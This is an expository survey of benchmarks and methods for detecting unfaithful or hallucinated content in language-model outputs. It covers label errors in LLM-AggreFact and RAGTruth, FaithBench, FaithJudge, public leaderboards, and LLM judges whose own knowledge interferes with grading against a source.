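ExpertQA scores have barely moved in two years, and faulty labels may be part of the reason. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 claims, most of them from LLM-AggreFact. They had four language models check every claim. They then read the cases where a model disagreed with the label and three LLM judges accepted its reasons. They judged 6.7% of all the claims to be mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. These shares do not apply to LLM-AggreFact as a whole, because they had already filtered the claims and balanced the labels.

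The 2026 leaders do worst on ExpertQA and AggreFact-CNN. After corrections and the removal of ambiguous cases, the number of claims labelled unsupported fell from 50 to 29 in the ExpertQA sample and from 47 to 21 in the AggreFact-CNN sample. On the original benchmark, a detector would have lost points for correctly marking the relabelled claims as supported.

Some cases were ambiguous because judging whether a claim is faithful to a document can depend on knowledge from outside it. One claim used the name "Red Devils" where the article had "United". A reader who knows that both names mean Manchester United will find the claim supported, but other readers may not.

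Cleaning the labels also changed the ranking of detectors. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already ahead of it, and OpenAI's o1 and two models trained to reason, one a version of Llama and the other of Qwen, overtook it. MiniCheck was weakest on claims that require several steps of reasoning. However, the cleaning procedure may favour large language models, because Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels only among those that differed from such models' verdicts. They left the four models used for this checking out of the ranking, but other large models may interpret ambiguous text in similar ways.

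### FaithLens: a verdict with an explanation

MiniCheck gives no reason for its verdicts, so a user has to search the document to find out what is wrong with a flagged claim. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to give both a verdict and an explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2 first wrote verdicts and explanations for 52,000 existing examples. The researchers kept the 28,000 that met three conditions: the verdict matched the label, the explanation made the correct label more probable to the model they were training, and the example helped that model with at least half of a varied set of other cases.

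Si and colleagues then trained FaithLens with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. FaithLens earned one reward for a correct verdict and another if its explanation led an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B to the correct verdict. Removing the second reward lowered both the accuracy and the quality of the explanations.

FaithLens was tested on about 1,200 claims from the cleaned collection, including claims from HoVer that require evidence from several Wikipedia articles. Performance was measured by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two labels and averages the results.

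| Detector | Average macro-F1 | Cost of checking the claims |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens, 8 billion parameters | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 80.7 | not given |
| AlignScore | 75.6 | not given |

FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to be meaningful on 1,200 claims, but its lead over the older small models is substantial. Its scores also varied the least across the twelve collections, ranging from 79.0 to 92.4. As with MiniCheck, splitting claims into facts made almost no difference, adding 0.2 points.

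In a comparison of 120 explanations, human judges rated FaithLens's more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%. The automatic scoring covered only explanations of correct verdicts, so it does not show whether FaithLens's explanation of a wrong verdict would help a user notice the mistake or persuade them to accept it.

### Detection without a GPU

Even these small models normally run on a GPU. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) tests methods that run on an ordinary laptop. It uses HaluEval, a dataset that pairs sound answers, replies and summaries with plausible but wrong ones that ChatGPT was instructed to write. The table gives AUROCs on 2,000 test examples per task.

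| Method | Question answering | Dialogue | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (shared word sequences) | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 |
| Similarity of overall meaning | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.528 |
| BERTScore | 0.821 | 0.637 | 0.469 |
| Entailment, 184 million parameters | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 |
| Entailment and similarity combined | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 |

The strong results for question answering probably overstate how well the methods would work on ordinary outputs. Faujdar and Kadvani counted greater overlap with the source as a sign of error, because ChatGPT's invented answers tended to stay closer to the source than the correct ones did. Accidental errors may not follow that pattern. Similarly, Tang and colleagues had left HaluEval out of LLM-AggreFact because errors written on request are unnatural.

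The near-chance results for summarisation had a simpler cause. The entailment model received only the first 800 characters of each document, and the median document had 3,458. Doubling the limit to 1,600 characters raised the AUROC from 0.567 to 0.629, but at 3,200 it fell back to 0.577 because many inputs then exceeded the length the model was designed for. Faujdar and Kadvani next used SummaC's approach, comparing every sentence of the summary with every 800-character piece of the document, taking the best score for each sentence and averaging the results. This raised the AUROC to 0.683 with the same model.

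That approach needs about twenty times as many comparisons. The laptop ran 3.9 comparisons a second, so a summary would take roughly five seconds. That is fast enough to check a batch of documents overnight, but with an AUROC of 0.683, the detector rates a sound summary as more likely to be faulty than a faulty one almost a third of the time.

### Does one operation cover both errors?

Tang and colleagues noted that researchers had mostly treated the two errors as separate problems. But checking a summary against its article and checking an answer against retrieved documents both end with computing M(D, c), so a better model for that step should improve both.

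MiniCheck's comparison step evidently also works on retrieved text, not only on supplied text. Two datasets in the benchmark, REVEAL and FactCheck-GPT, pair claims with evidence retrieved after a model had answered. MiniCheck scored 86.2% and 74.7% on them without any adjustment, compared with 69.9% to 77.3% on the four collections of summaries.

But none of these scores measures factuality. As Do Rosario and Atef explain, LLM-AggreFact counts a claim as unsupported if the document doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. Tang and colleagues also left out the labels from FActScore, which checks biographies against outside evidence, because the annotators might have consulted different articles than a detector would retrieve. Many of the labels would then have looked wrong, even though the comparison was the same.

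A verdict of "unsupported" is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false. In FactCheck-GPT, the label covers claims that the evidence refutes or only partly supports, as well as claims for which the search returned something irrelevant. About 76% of the test claims have this label, but they are not necessarily all false.

Nor does "supported" mean true, because the detector takes the document, in the words of Bespoke Labs, as the "source of truth".

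The rule that one supporting document is enough creates another problem when the documents come from a search. Suppose a detector wrongly finds support in 5% of documents that contain none. If it checked an unsupported claim against five such documents and its mistakes were independent, it would pass the claim 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Real mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, but extra documents can only raise the chance that a claim passes.

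The correct value of M for a statement depends on the choice of documents. The table gives this value for each metformin statement from the patient note, checked first against the note and then against a pharmacology handbook.

| Statement | True? | Note | Handbook | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient takes 500 mg twice daily (note current). | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Metformin is often the first drug prescribed. | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
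| The patient takes 500 mg twice daily (note outdated). | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The patient takes 1,000 mg twice daily. | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the handbook raises the detector's balanced accuracy for factuality from 50% to 75%, because the detector now accepts the true general remark. Accepting that remark also lowers its balanced accuracy for faithfulness from 100% to 75%, because the remark isn't in the note.

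The outdated dose passes the check either way. It would still pass if the doctor's latest prescription were added, because the old note supports the claim and one supporting document is enough. To catch the error, someone would have to remove the old note or give the detector a rule that newer records override older ones.

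## FaithBench: summaries on which detectors disagree

The collections in LLM-AggreFact mix easy and hard claims, while *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on hard cases. The researchers chose passages for which existing detectors had disagreed about the summaries, then had people label the summaries. The original MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 50.1%, which is chance level, when it judged each summary as a whole. The score is low partly because of how the researchers chose the passages.

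### How the collection was built

The passages and summaries came from a public leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation. Most of the passages are about 100 to 400 words long, and some combine unrelated facts to induce errors. For example, one says that "Hourglass" is a song by the duo Disclosure and also the title of a James Taylor album. GPT-4o's summary put the song on the album.

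Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on summaries by ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all since superseded. The detectors were True-NLI and TrueTeacher from Google, Vectara's own HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as LLM judges. The researchers kept a passage if the detectors disagreed on at least seven of its ten summaries. They then removed passages that required knowledge of European sports or contained stray captions and advertisements, leaving 75 passages and 750 summaries.

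Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting such errors, labelled the summaries. Two or three of them compared each summary with its passage, marked any words the passage did not support, and gave each marked stretch one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning | Passage | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Contradicted or unsupported, with no excuse | I ordered a pizza from downstairs. | The pizza is yummy. |
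| Benign | Unsupported, but backed by general knowledge or sensible inference | President Biden visited Japan today. | Joe Biden was in Japan today. |
| Questionable | Readers may disagree on whether it is an error | A train arrived 2 hours and 45 minutes behind schedule. | The delay was nearly 3 hours. |

A summary that no annotator marked counts as consistent. Any other summary gets the worst label that any annotator gave it, on a scale from benign (mildest) to unwanted (worst).

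The "benign" label mostly covers claims that are true but unsupported, along with some inferences. For example, one passage gives the share of minority students at the University of Mississippi and the number of countries its students come from, and the summary calls the student body diverse. Maynez and colleagues told their annotators not to mark anything a reader could infer, so those annotators might not have marked this description.

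The annotators often disagreed at first but settled many of their differences in discussion. Their agreement afterwards, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.749 on unwanted and consistent summaries, and 0.679 when benign summaries were included.

Model rankings also depend on whether benign additions count as errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third among the ten models when only unwanted errors counted, with errors in 48% of its summaries. It ranked seventh, with 83%, when questionable and benign content also counted. A benign addition was the worst fault in 21% of its summaries.

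### What choosing by disagreement does to the scores

When five detectors split three to two on a summary, at least two are wrong, whatever the correct answer is. A collection made mostly of such cases therefore pulls the detectors' average accuracy towards 50%, however well they do elsewhere. FaithBench scores don't estimate how often a detector errs on ordinary summaries, and Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings hold only for these difficult cases.

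The selection also favours disputed errors over errors that all five detectors missed, because a summary does not count as challenging if every detector passes its false detail. Such errors matter a great deal to users, since a second detector would not expose them, but FaithBench includes them only by chance.

Bao and colleagues counted questionable summaries as errors and benign ones as sound. The best detector, RAGAS, splits a summary into claims and has GPT-4o check each one. Its balanced accuracy was 62.3%. Most detectors were too lenient. For nine of them, over 70% of their mistakes came from passing unwanted errors as consistent.

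### Detectors on four collections

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested detectors on FaithBench and three other sets of summaries. They left out FaithBench's benign and questionable summaries, which made the task clearer. The table gives the balanced accuracy, in per cent, of some of these detectors at judging whole summaries. GPT-4o appears twice because it received two prompts, one written for Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding leaderboard.

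| Detector | News (AggreFact) | RAGTruth | Council meetings (TofuEval) | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simpler prompt (helped choose FaithBench) | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o, FACTS prompt | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini, FACTS prompt | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
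| HHEM-2.1-Open (helped choose FaithBench) | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |

No detector reached an average of 78%, and none scored above 68.8% on FaithBench. MiniCheck was not used to choose the passages, but its score also fell by more than 20 points, so the low scores are not limited to the detectors used for the selection. Detectors trained on similar data may well do poorly on the same summaries.

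Splitting summaries into claims helped the small detectors on FaithBench. HHEM-2.1-Open rose from 52.6% to 66.7%, and AlignScore's larger version from 50.3% to 62.8%. A small detector that reads a whole summary may overlook one wrong detail among several correct ones. Splitting had not helped MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact, but the text being split there was usually a single sentence. On council meetings, splitting lowered HHEM-2.1-Open's score by more than eight points.

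### FaithJudge: showing the judge labelled summaries

Tamber and colleagues then gave an LLM judge information that an ordinary detector does not have. Their method, FaithJudge, shows the judge other models' summaries of the same article with their human labels, which include the words the annotators marked, the related part of the article and the type of error. They tested it on FaithBench by giving the judge, for each summary it assessed, the nine others with their labels. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%.

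| Human label | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 322 | 74 |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 |
| Benign | 34 | 50 |

The 84.0% comes from the top two rows, which show that FaithJudge caught 81% of the unwanted summaries and passed 87% of the consistent ones. It caught more errors when given more labelled examples, but also raised slightly more false alarms. The examples probably help because different models make errors at the same point in an article. If one example is marked for putting "Hourglass" on the wrong album, the judge can check that point in the next summary.

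This makes FaithJudge well suited to ranking models. Every new model can summarise the same articles, so the researchers can reuse the labels each time. But a doctor with a summary of a new patient's record has no labelled summaries of that record, and labelling several by hand would take longer than checking the one summary directly.

FaithJudge's rankings come closer to human judgement than those of Vectara's existing leaderboard. Ten models form 45 pairs, and FaithJudge ordered six of them differently from the human labels, compared with 16 for the leaderboard. The error rates are less dependable than the rankings because they vary with the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 outputs by o3-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29, o3-mini 64 and Llama 4 Maverick 94. When ranking the three models' outputs, all three judges put Llama 4 Maverick last and differed only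 on whether Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini was best.

FaithJudge also handles true additions poorly. When the researchers had it label summaries as consistent, benign or unwanted, it labelled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries correctly, marking 51 as consistent and 23 as unwanted. It may fail to detect that a fact is missing from the article if it learned that fact in training. Because of these errors, the researchers use FaithJudge only for two-way verdicts. It flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries in that setting, so it penalises true background inconsistently.

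### Planted errors and natural errors

The errors in FaithBench are natural: models made them when asked for ordinary summaries. Other collections contain planted errors, which researchers insert by hand or ask a model to write. Planting errors saves most of the labelling work but can give misleading results.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared detectors on planted and natural errors. They treated HaluEval's errors as planted because ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers on request. For natural errors, they used two existing collections and a new one, TRIVIA+, which contains 3,224 answers by three models to questions with reference texts. The texts range from Wikipedia articles to medical documents and are up to 94,000 characters long. To find more errors, the researchers kept questions on which one model's answer shared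 few words with the known correct answer. Two to six people labelled each sentence, and about 35% of the answers were unfaithful.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), with 1 as a perfect score.

| Detector | HaluEval (planted) | RAGTruth questions (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained on examples from the same collection | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
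| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |

Every detector had an F1 below 0.7 on every collection of natural errors. These scores somewhat exaggerate the difference from HaluEval, because F1 falls when errors are rarer and half of HaluEval's answers are wrong. But the trained model's recall, which does not depend on how common errors are, also fell, from 99.3% on HaluEval to 70.0% on RAGTruth and 77.2% on TRIVIA+. The model had evidently learned to recognise the style of ChatGPT's deliberate errors, which helps little in detecting accidental ones.

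Long documents made detection harder still. On TRIVIA+, the six detectors' F1 scores were 0.09 to 0.23 lower for reference texts over 5,000 characters than for those under 1,000. The LLM judge's score fell the least, to 0.621. The trained model and two versions of SelfCheckGPT dropped to about 0.51. Flagging every answer as wrong would score 0.52 if 35% of the answers to long texts were wrong, the same share as in the whole collection.

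Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested a cheaper method. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings. The detector averages three scores:

- how far the answer's embedding is from that of the closest source document
- how weakly the documents entail the answer's least supported sentence
- the share of the answer's content words with no close match in the documents

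Sinha set the threshold for each collection so that the detector would catch about 95% of the errors, then counted how many sound answers it flagged.

| Collection | Origin of the errors | Errors caught | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, on request | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models, by accident | 94.5% | 87.7% |

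A detector can identify a swapped answer by its distance from the document, because the answer belongs to a different question. A plausible wrong answer is harder to detect because it uses much the same words as a correct one. On HaluEval, plausible wrong answers and correct answers had average scores of 0.33 and 0.30, so a threshold low enough to catch nearly all the errors also flagged every correct answer.

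HaluEval's errors are planted, as the swapped answers are, although Sinha describes them as real. The RAGTruth result is therefore better evidence about natural errors, and it is nearly as bad. The requirement to catch 95% of errors is also severe. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge on HaluEval, caught only 67% of the errors while flagging 7% of the sound answers. With a threshold set to catch the same share of errors, the embedding method would still have flagged about 78% of the sound answers.

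HaluEval therefore made one detector look almost perfect and another look worthless, depending on whether the detector had trained on HaluEval's own examples. Neither result measures how well a detector handles accidental errors.

### RAGTruth and its missing labels

RAGTruth, published by Niu and colleagues in 2024, has become a standard source of natural errors. It contains outputs from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The models summarised articles, answered questions from retrieved passages, and described businesses from structured data from the review site Yelp. Human annotators marked the words in each output that the source contradicted or did not support.

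RAGTruth's original annotators seem to have missed many errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAGTruth++, in which two annotators independently relabelled 408 of the outputs. The number of stretches of text marked as errors rose from 86 to 865. The increase probably reflects a stricter standard as well as oversights, given how much the FaithBench annotators disagreed on borderline cases.

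Yu and colleagues also relabelled the full test set of 2,675 outputs. A language model first picked out 1,546 outputs where its verdict differed from the original label, and two of the researchers then reviewed each one. They report 1.68 times more cases of error than the original labels recorded. This evidence is weaker than that from RAGTruth++, because the researchers were testing their own detector, which was also built on a language model. The first step may therefore have biased the corrections towards errors that such models detect. However, the researchers checked 70 outputs whose labels they had left unchanged and found over 98% of those labels correct.

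Chen and colleagues show that an LLM judge's score can depend heavily on who writes the labels. A judge given three worked examples had an F1 of 0.692 on TRIVIA+ against human labels and 0.929 against labels written by a language model.

When annotators miss an error, a detector that correctly flags it seems to raise a false alarm. Some detectors may therefore be more precise on RAGTruth than they appear. Some of the apparent false alarms there from one model in Hobbs and Hinson's system may have been real errors, and so may some of the flags that Sinha's method raised on answers labelled sound. In ExpertQA, Seo and colleagues found mostly the opposite mistake, supported claims labelled unsupported.

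More complete labels also reveal errors that detectors miss. Yu and colleagues tested Vectara's commercial detector on RAGTruth++ and found that it caught only 26.9% of the faulty outputs, though every output it flagged contained an error. On their own relabelled version of the full test set, it caught 60.8%, and 89.4% of its flags were correct. Their detector, RT4CHART, splits an answer into claims and checks each one against overlapping sections of the source, then against the whole source. It caught 71.8% of the faulty outputs in RAGTruth++, and 84.5% of its flags were correct.

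### Two public leaderboards

Vectara uses its detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), to rank language models. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. HHEM scores every summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, which here means a faithfulness error. Vectara publishes the share of each model's summaries that are hallucinations. This rate excludes articles that the model declines to summarise, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarised.

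The current set of articles replaced an easier set of about 1,000, on which the leading models had become hard to tell apart. When the new set launched in late 2025, Vectara reported a hallucination rate of 3.3% for Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the lowest of any model. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

These rates do not show that the larger models state more falsehoods. The prompt tells models to use only the passage, without inference or outside knowledge, so even a true addition breaks the instructions. HHEM's score does not separate true additions from false ones. A model that often added benign background, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in FaithBench, would do badly on this test even if everything it added was correct.

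The rates may also be too low for every model if HHEM misses as many errors here as it did on RAGTruth++. The ranking of the models could still be correct if HHEM misses a similar share of each model's errors. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the articles are not public.

Vectara also sells error detection. Its launch announcement ends by offering customers HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, so the company benefits if buyers think these errors are common and HHEM is the way to measure them. However, Vectara staff helped write the FaithBench and FaithJudge papers, which both plainly report HHEM's poor results.

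FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) introduced to rank models including its own, uses LLM judges instead of a small trained detector. A model receives a document and a request that calls for a long answer. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the judges first decide whether the response properly addresses the request, then whether the document fully supports the response. The first check prevents a model from scoring well with a short, evasive reply that makes no claims that could be wrong. Vectara's test has no such check, apart from counting refusals.

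The original version of FACTS Grounding combined verdicts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, because a judge may favour models from its own family. A second version uses newer judges and is part of a wider set of tests, on which Google DeepMind (2025) published scores for 15 models. The overall score averages FACTS Grounding with tests of answering from memory, from web searches and about images. A model can therefore raise its overall score by knowing more facts, even if it is no more faithful to the documents it is given.

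## When a judge's own knowledge interferes

FaithJudge mislabelled most of FaithBench's benign additions, perhaps because an LLM judge can miss that a fact is absent from the source when the fact is part of the judge's own knowledge. Researchers have tested this by giving judges text that contradicts their knowledge but that they are supposed to use. In the most direct test, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026) gave thirteen judges incorrect reference answers.

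### Grading with the wrong answer key

An LLM judge that grades answers usually receives the question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded. It checks whether the two answers agree. This is a faithfulness check with the reference as the source, so the verdict should not depend on whether the reference is true.

Lee and colleagues took about 3,450 questions from four collections: NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly about people), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). They replaced each reference answer with a different one, then had GPT-4o write a full-sentence answer to match each version. For the question of how many campuses the University of California has, the original reference is 10 and the swapped one is 126. Pairing each written answer with each reference gives the judge four cases to grade.

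| Reference shown to the judge | Answer to grade | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | There are 10. | Correct |
| 10 | There are 126. | Incorrect |
| 126 | There are 126. | Correct |
| 126 | There are 10. | Incorrect |

In a random swap like this one, the new reference is another answer of the same type from the same collection. In a plausible swap, the new reference is a believable wrong answer that GPT-5 suggested, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what makes up Iceland. The researchers kept only swaps that contradicted the judges' own answers and checked the cases by hand.

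The judges were three GPT, three Llama and seven Qwen models. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of them lost when the reference changed.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, trained to reason | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
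| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

With the original references, all five judges graded more than 91% of the cases correctly. With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 49.8%, about the 50% expected from guessing. Real sources rarely contain anything as absurd as the random swaps, so the results with plausible swaps better indicate how judges would perform in ordinary use.

With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's main mistake was rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference but were false. It accepted only 14% of them. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to reason accepted 93% of those answers, but its main mistake was accepting the original answers, which were true but no longer matched the reference. It accepted 76% of them.

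### Why poor instruction-following is not the main cause

Lee and colleagues tested whether the judges were bad at following the instructions or were confused by any change of reference. They found questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The task and the instructions stayed the same, but the new reference agreed with the judge's parametric knowledge. On NQ-Open the loss of accuracy almost vanished, whereas a judge that could not follow the instructions should have done badly here too.

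The control has a weakness. The judge had answered all of its questions wrongly according to the original reference, so its knowledge of those subjects was probably shaky. Although the original reference contradicted the judge's own answer each time, the judge graded about as accurately with it as with the swapped reference. Disagreement alone therefore does not seem to cause the failure, and the judge's knowledge probably also has to be firm.

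Other results fit that explanation. Judges lost more accuracy when the swapped reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. One swap to a famous person named Dwayne Johnson, instead of John Hurt, as the actor who played the Elephant Man. Judges also lost more accuracy on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

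GPT-4o's written reasoning shows the conflict. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which it graded correctly when asked for only a verdict but wrongly when asked to reason first. In all 50, it had rejected the reference answer. One question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, with the reference answer changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. GPT-4o noted that the answer it was grading matched the reference, but called the reference incorrect and marked the answer wrong.

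### True additions to summaries

Question answering is easy for a judge because it only has to compare two short answers. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* tests judges on whole summaries, using the FHSumBench collection. Each judge reads an article and a summary, then gives separate verdicts on faithfulness and factuality.

FHSumBench contains 1,336 summaries of news articles. The researchers started from summaries that earlier annotators had found correct, and inserted a short description after a name in about two thirds of them. One summary reports that a woman charged with murdering a girl is in custody at a hospital in Belfast. One version describes Belfast as "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but not mentioned in the article, and another falsely calls it "a city in America".

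The table shows the percentage of summaries in each category that the judges labelled correctly, along with a combined score, macro-F1.

| Summaries | Number | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with retrieval | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True addition | 501 | 41 | 44 | 41 | 18 |
| False addition | 410 | 95 | 83 | 79 | 94 |
| No addition | 425 | 51 | 65 | 66 | 76 |
| Macro-F1 | | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

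GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing, but these scores probably understate GPT-4o's advantage. Two yes-or-no verdicts allow four labels, but the collection has no faithful summaries that are false, because the researchers assumed that the articles were correct. The judges' scores seem to be averages over all four labels, while the score for guessing seems to be an average over only three. If we average the three percentages in the table instead, GPT-4o was right 62% of the time, compared with 32% for guessing.

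True additions, which are factually correct but unfaithful to the source, were the hardest category for GPT-4o. A judge that confuses truth with faithfulness can still label a false addition correctly, because it is both untrue and unfaithful, but the same confusion leads to a wrong label on a true addition. GPT-4o also mislabelled about half of the summaries that had no addition, so interference from its own knowledge cannot explain all its mistakes.

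Larger models did not reliably do better. Among seven sizes of Qwen2.5, macro-F1 rose from 0.22 for the smallest to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model, then fell to 0.45 for the 72-billion one. The two largest recognised fewer than a fifth of the true additions, compared with 41% for the 14-billion model. The researchers attribute this to larger models knowing more and so accepting more true statements without checking whether the article contains them.

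Their direct evidence is a review of 30 errors that GPT-4o made when told to think step by step. In 19 of them, it labelled a summary as adding nothing to the article, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it treated the added words as if they came from the article. For example, one summary called Scotland a "home nation of the United Kingdom", a phrase that was not in the article. GPT-4o described the phrase as factual but irrelevant and labelled the summary faithful.

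### Filling gaps in the evidence

Judges also use their own knowledge when a source contains only part of the evidence for a claim. Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *InteGround*, gave models sets of statements that together prove a conclusion, and then removed some of the statements. One conclusion is that the northern hemisphere gets the most sunlight in summer. The proof needs three statements:

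- The northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth.
- A hemisphere of the earth is a place.
- A place gets the most sunlight when it is in summer.

Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B still judged that the evidence proved the conclusion when the only statement left was that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere. On 340 conclusions of this kind from elementary science, GPT-4o judged 97% of the complete sets of evidence correctly, but only 34% of the incomplete ones. A much smaller entailment model was correct on 87% of the complete sets and 79% of the incomplete ones.

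The pattern reversed on MuSiQue, a collection of more obscure facts, such as which carmakers opened American factories in 1981. GPT-4o judged 84% of the incomplete sets correctly but only 48% of the complete ones. We would expect this if GPT-4o fills gaps only where it knows the missing facts, although MuSiQue's longer passages may also have made the proofs harder to follow.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, looked for the same habit in fact-checking. A model reads a document, decides whether it supports or refutes a claim, and cites the sentences it used. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again. A model that depends on the evidence should now answer that there is not enough information. With a₀ for the model's accuracy before the deletion and a₁ for its accuracy afterwards,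 they calculate:

relative drop = 1 − a₁ / a₀

Ideally the drop is 100%, because a model without evidence should stop giving the original verdict. On claims about Wikipedia articles, the drop was 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 55% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the remaining verdicts were legitimate, since a document may support a claim in more than one place. But after four rounds of deletion, Llama kept about a third of its original accuracy and GPT-4o-mini about a fifth.

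### A verdict about truth instead of faithfulness

A judge asked whether a summary is faithful may therefore assess whether it is true instead. It could pass the general remark about metformin, which is true but absent from the patient note. It could also fail a summary that correctly reports an unusual treatment recorded in the note.

When a judge accepts a true claim that the source doesn't contain, the error matters mainly to users who need the summary to keep to its source. Rejecting a faithful summary is worse in practice. This error is most likely when the source contradicts what the judge learned in training, as a new medical guideline or a surprising news report might, and readers have the most to learn from such sources.

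The model that wrote the text may also have the same knowledge as the judge. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, gave Llama 4 Scout data that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and instructed it to preserve every value. The model wrote 1620, the correct year. A judge with the same knowledge could easily accept this output, although it contains a clear faithfulness error.

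### Evidence on newer judges

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points of accuracy on any collection, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B did far better than the ordinary version. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not remove the problem. This is right for model size alone, because some larger ordinary Qwen models lost more accuracy than smaller ones. But their figures suggest that training to reason can help a great deal, at least in larger models. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning model still lost 40 points with random swaps on SciQ.

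Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) are more pessimistic in *Task Matters*. They had GPT-4o grade 50 answers against references and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human graders, and 0.90 between the human graders themselves. One question was whether a toothache can be treated at home. The reference answer was yes, and the answer being graded agreed, but it repeated advice from the supplied passage to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. A user would have welcomed the warning, but the grade was wrong because the task was to compare the answer with the reference.

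Sun and colleagues warn that this bias may be worse in stronger models. They base the warning on GPT-5.2, which they tested only at answering questions. When the model was told to answer from a passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage made implausible claims that contradicted the model's knowledge than if the passage agreed with that knowledge. GPT-5's results as a judge suggest that the warning is too strong for short reference answers. It may still apply to long documents, where checking a claim is more like answering a question from a passage.

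Kochelka and colleagues studied more recent judges. Nine open models turned small sets of data into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Some sets contained true facts about the Czech Republic and Slovakia. In others, the researchers had replaced names and dates with real but incorrect ones (counterfactual data) or invented ones (fictional data). LLM judges then scored each output from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the data.

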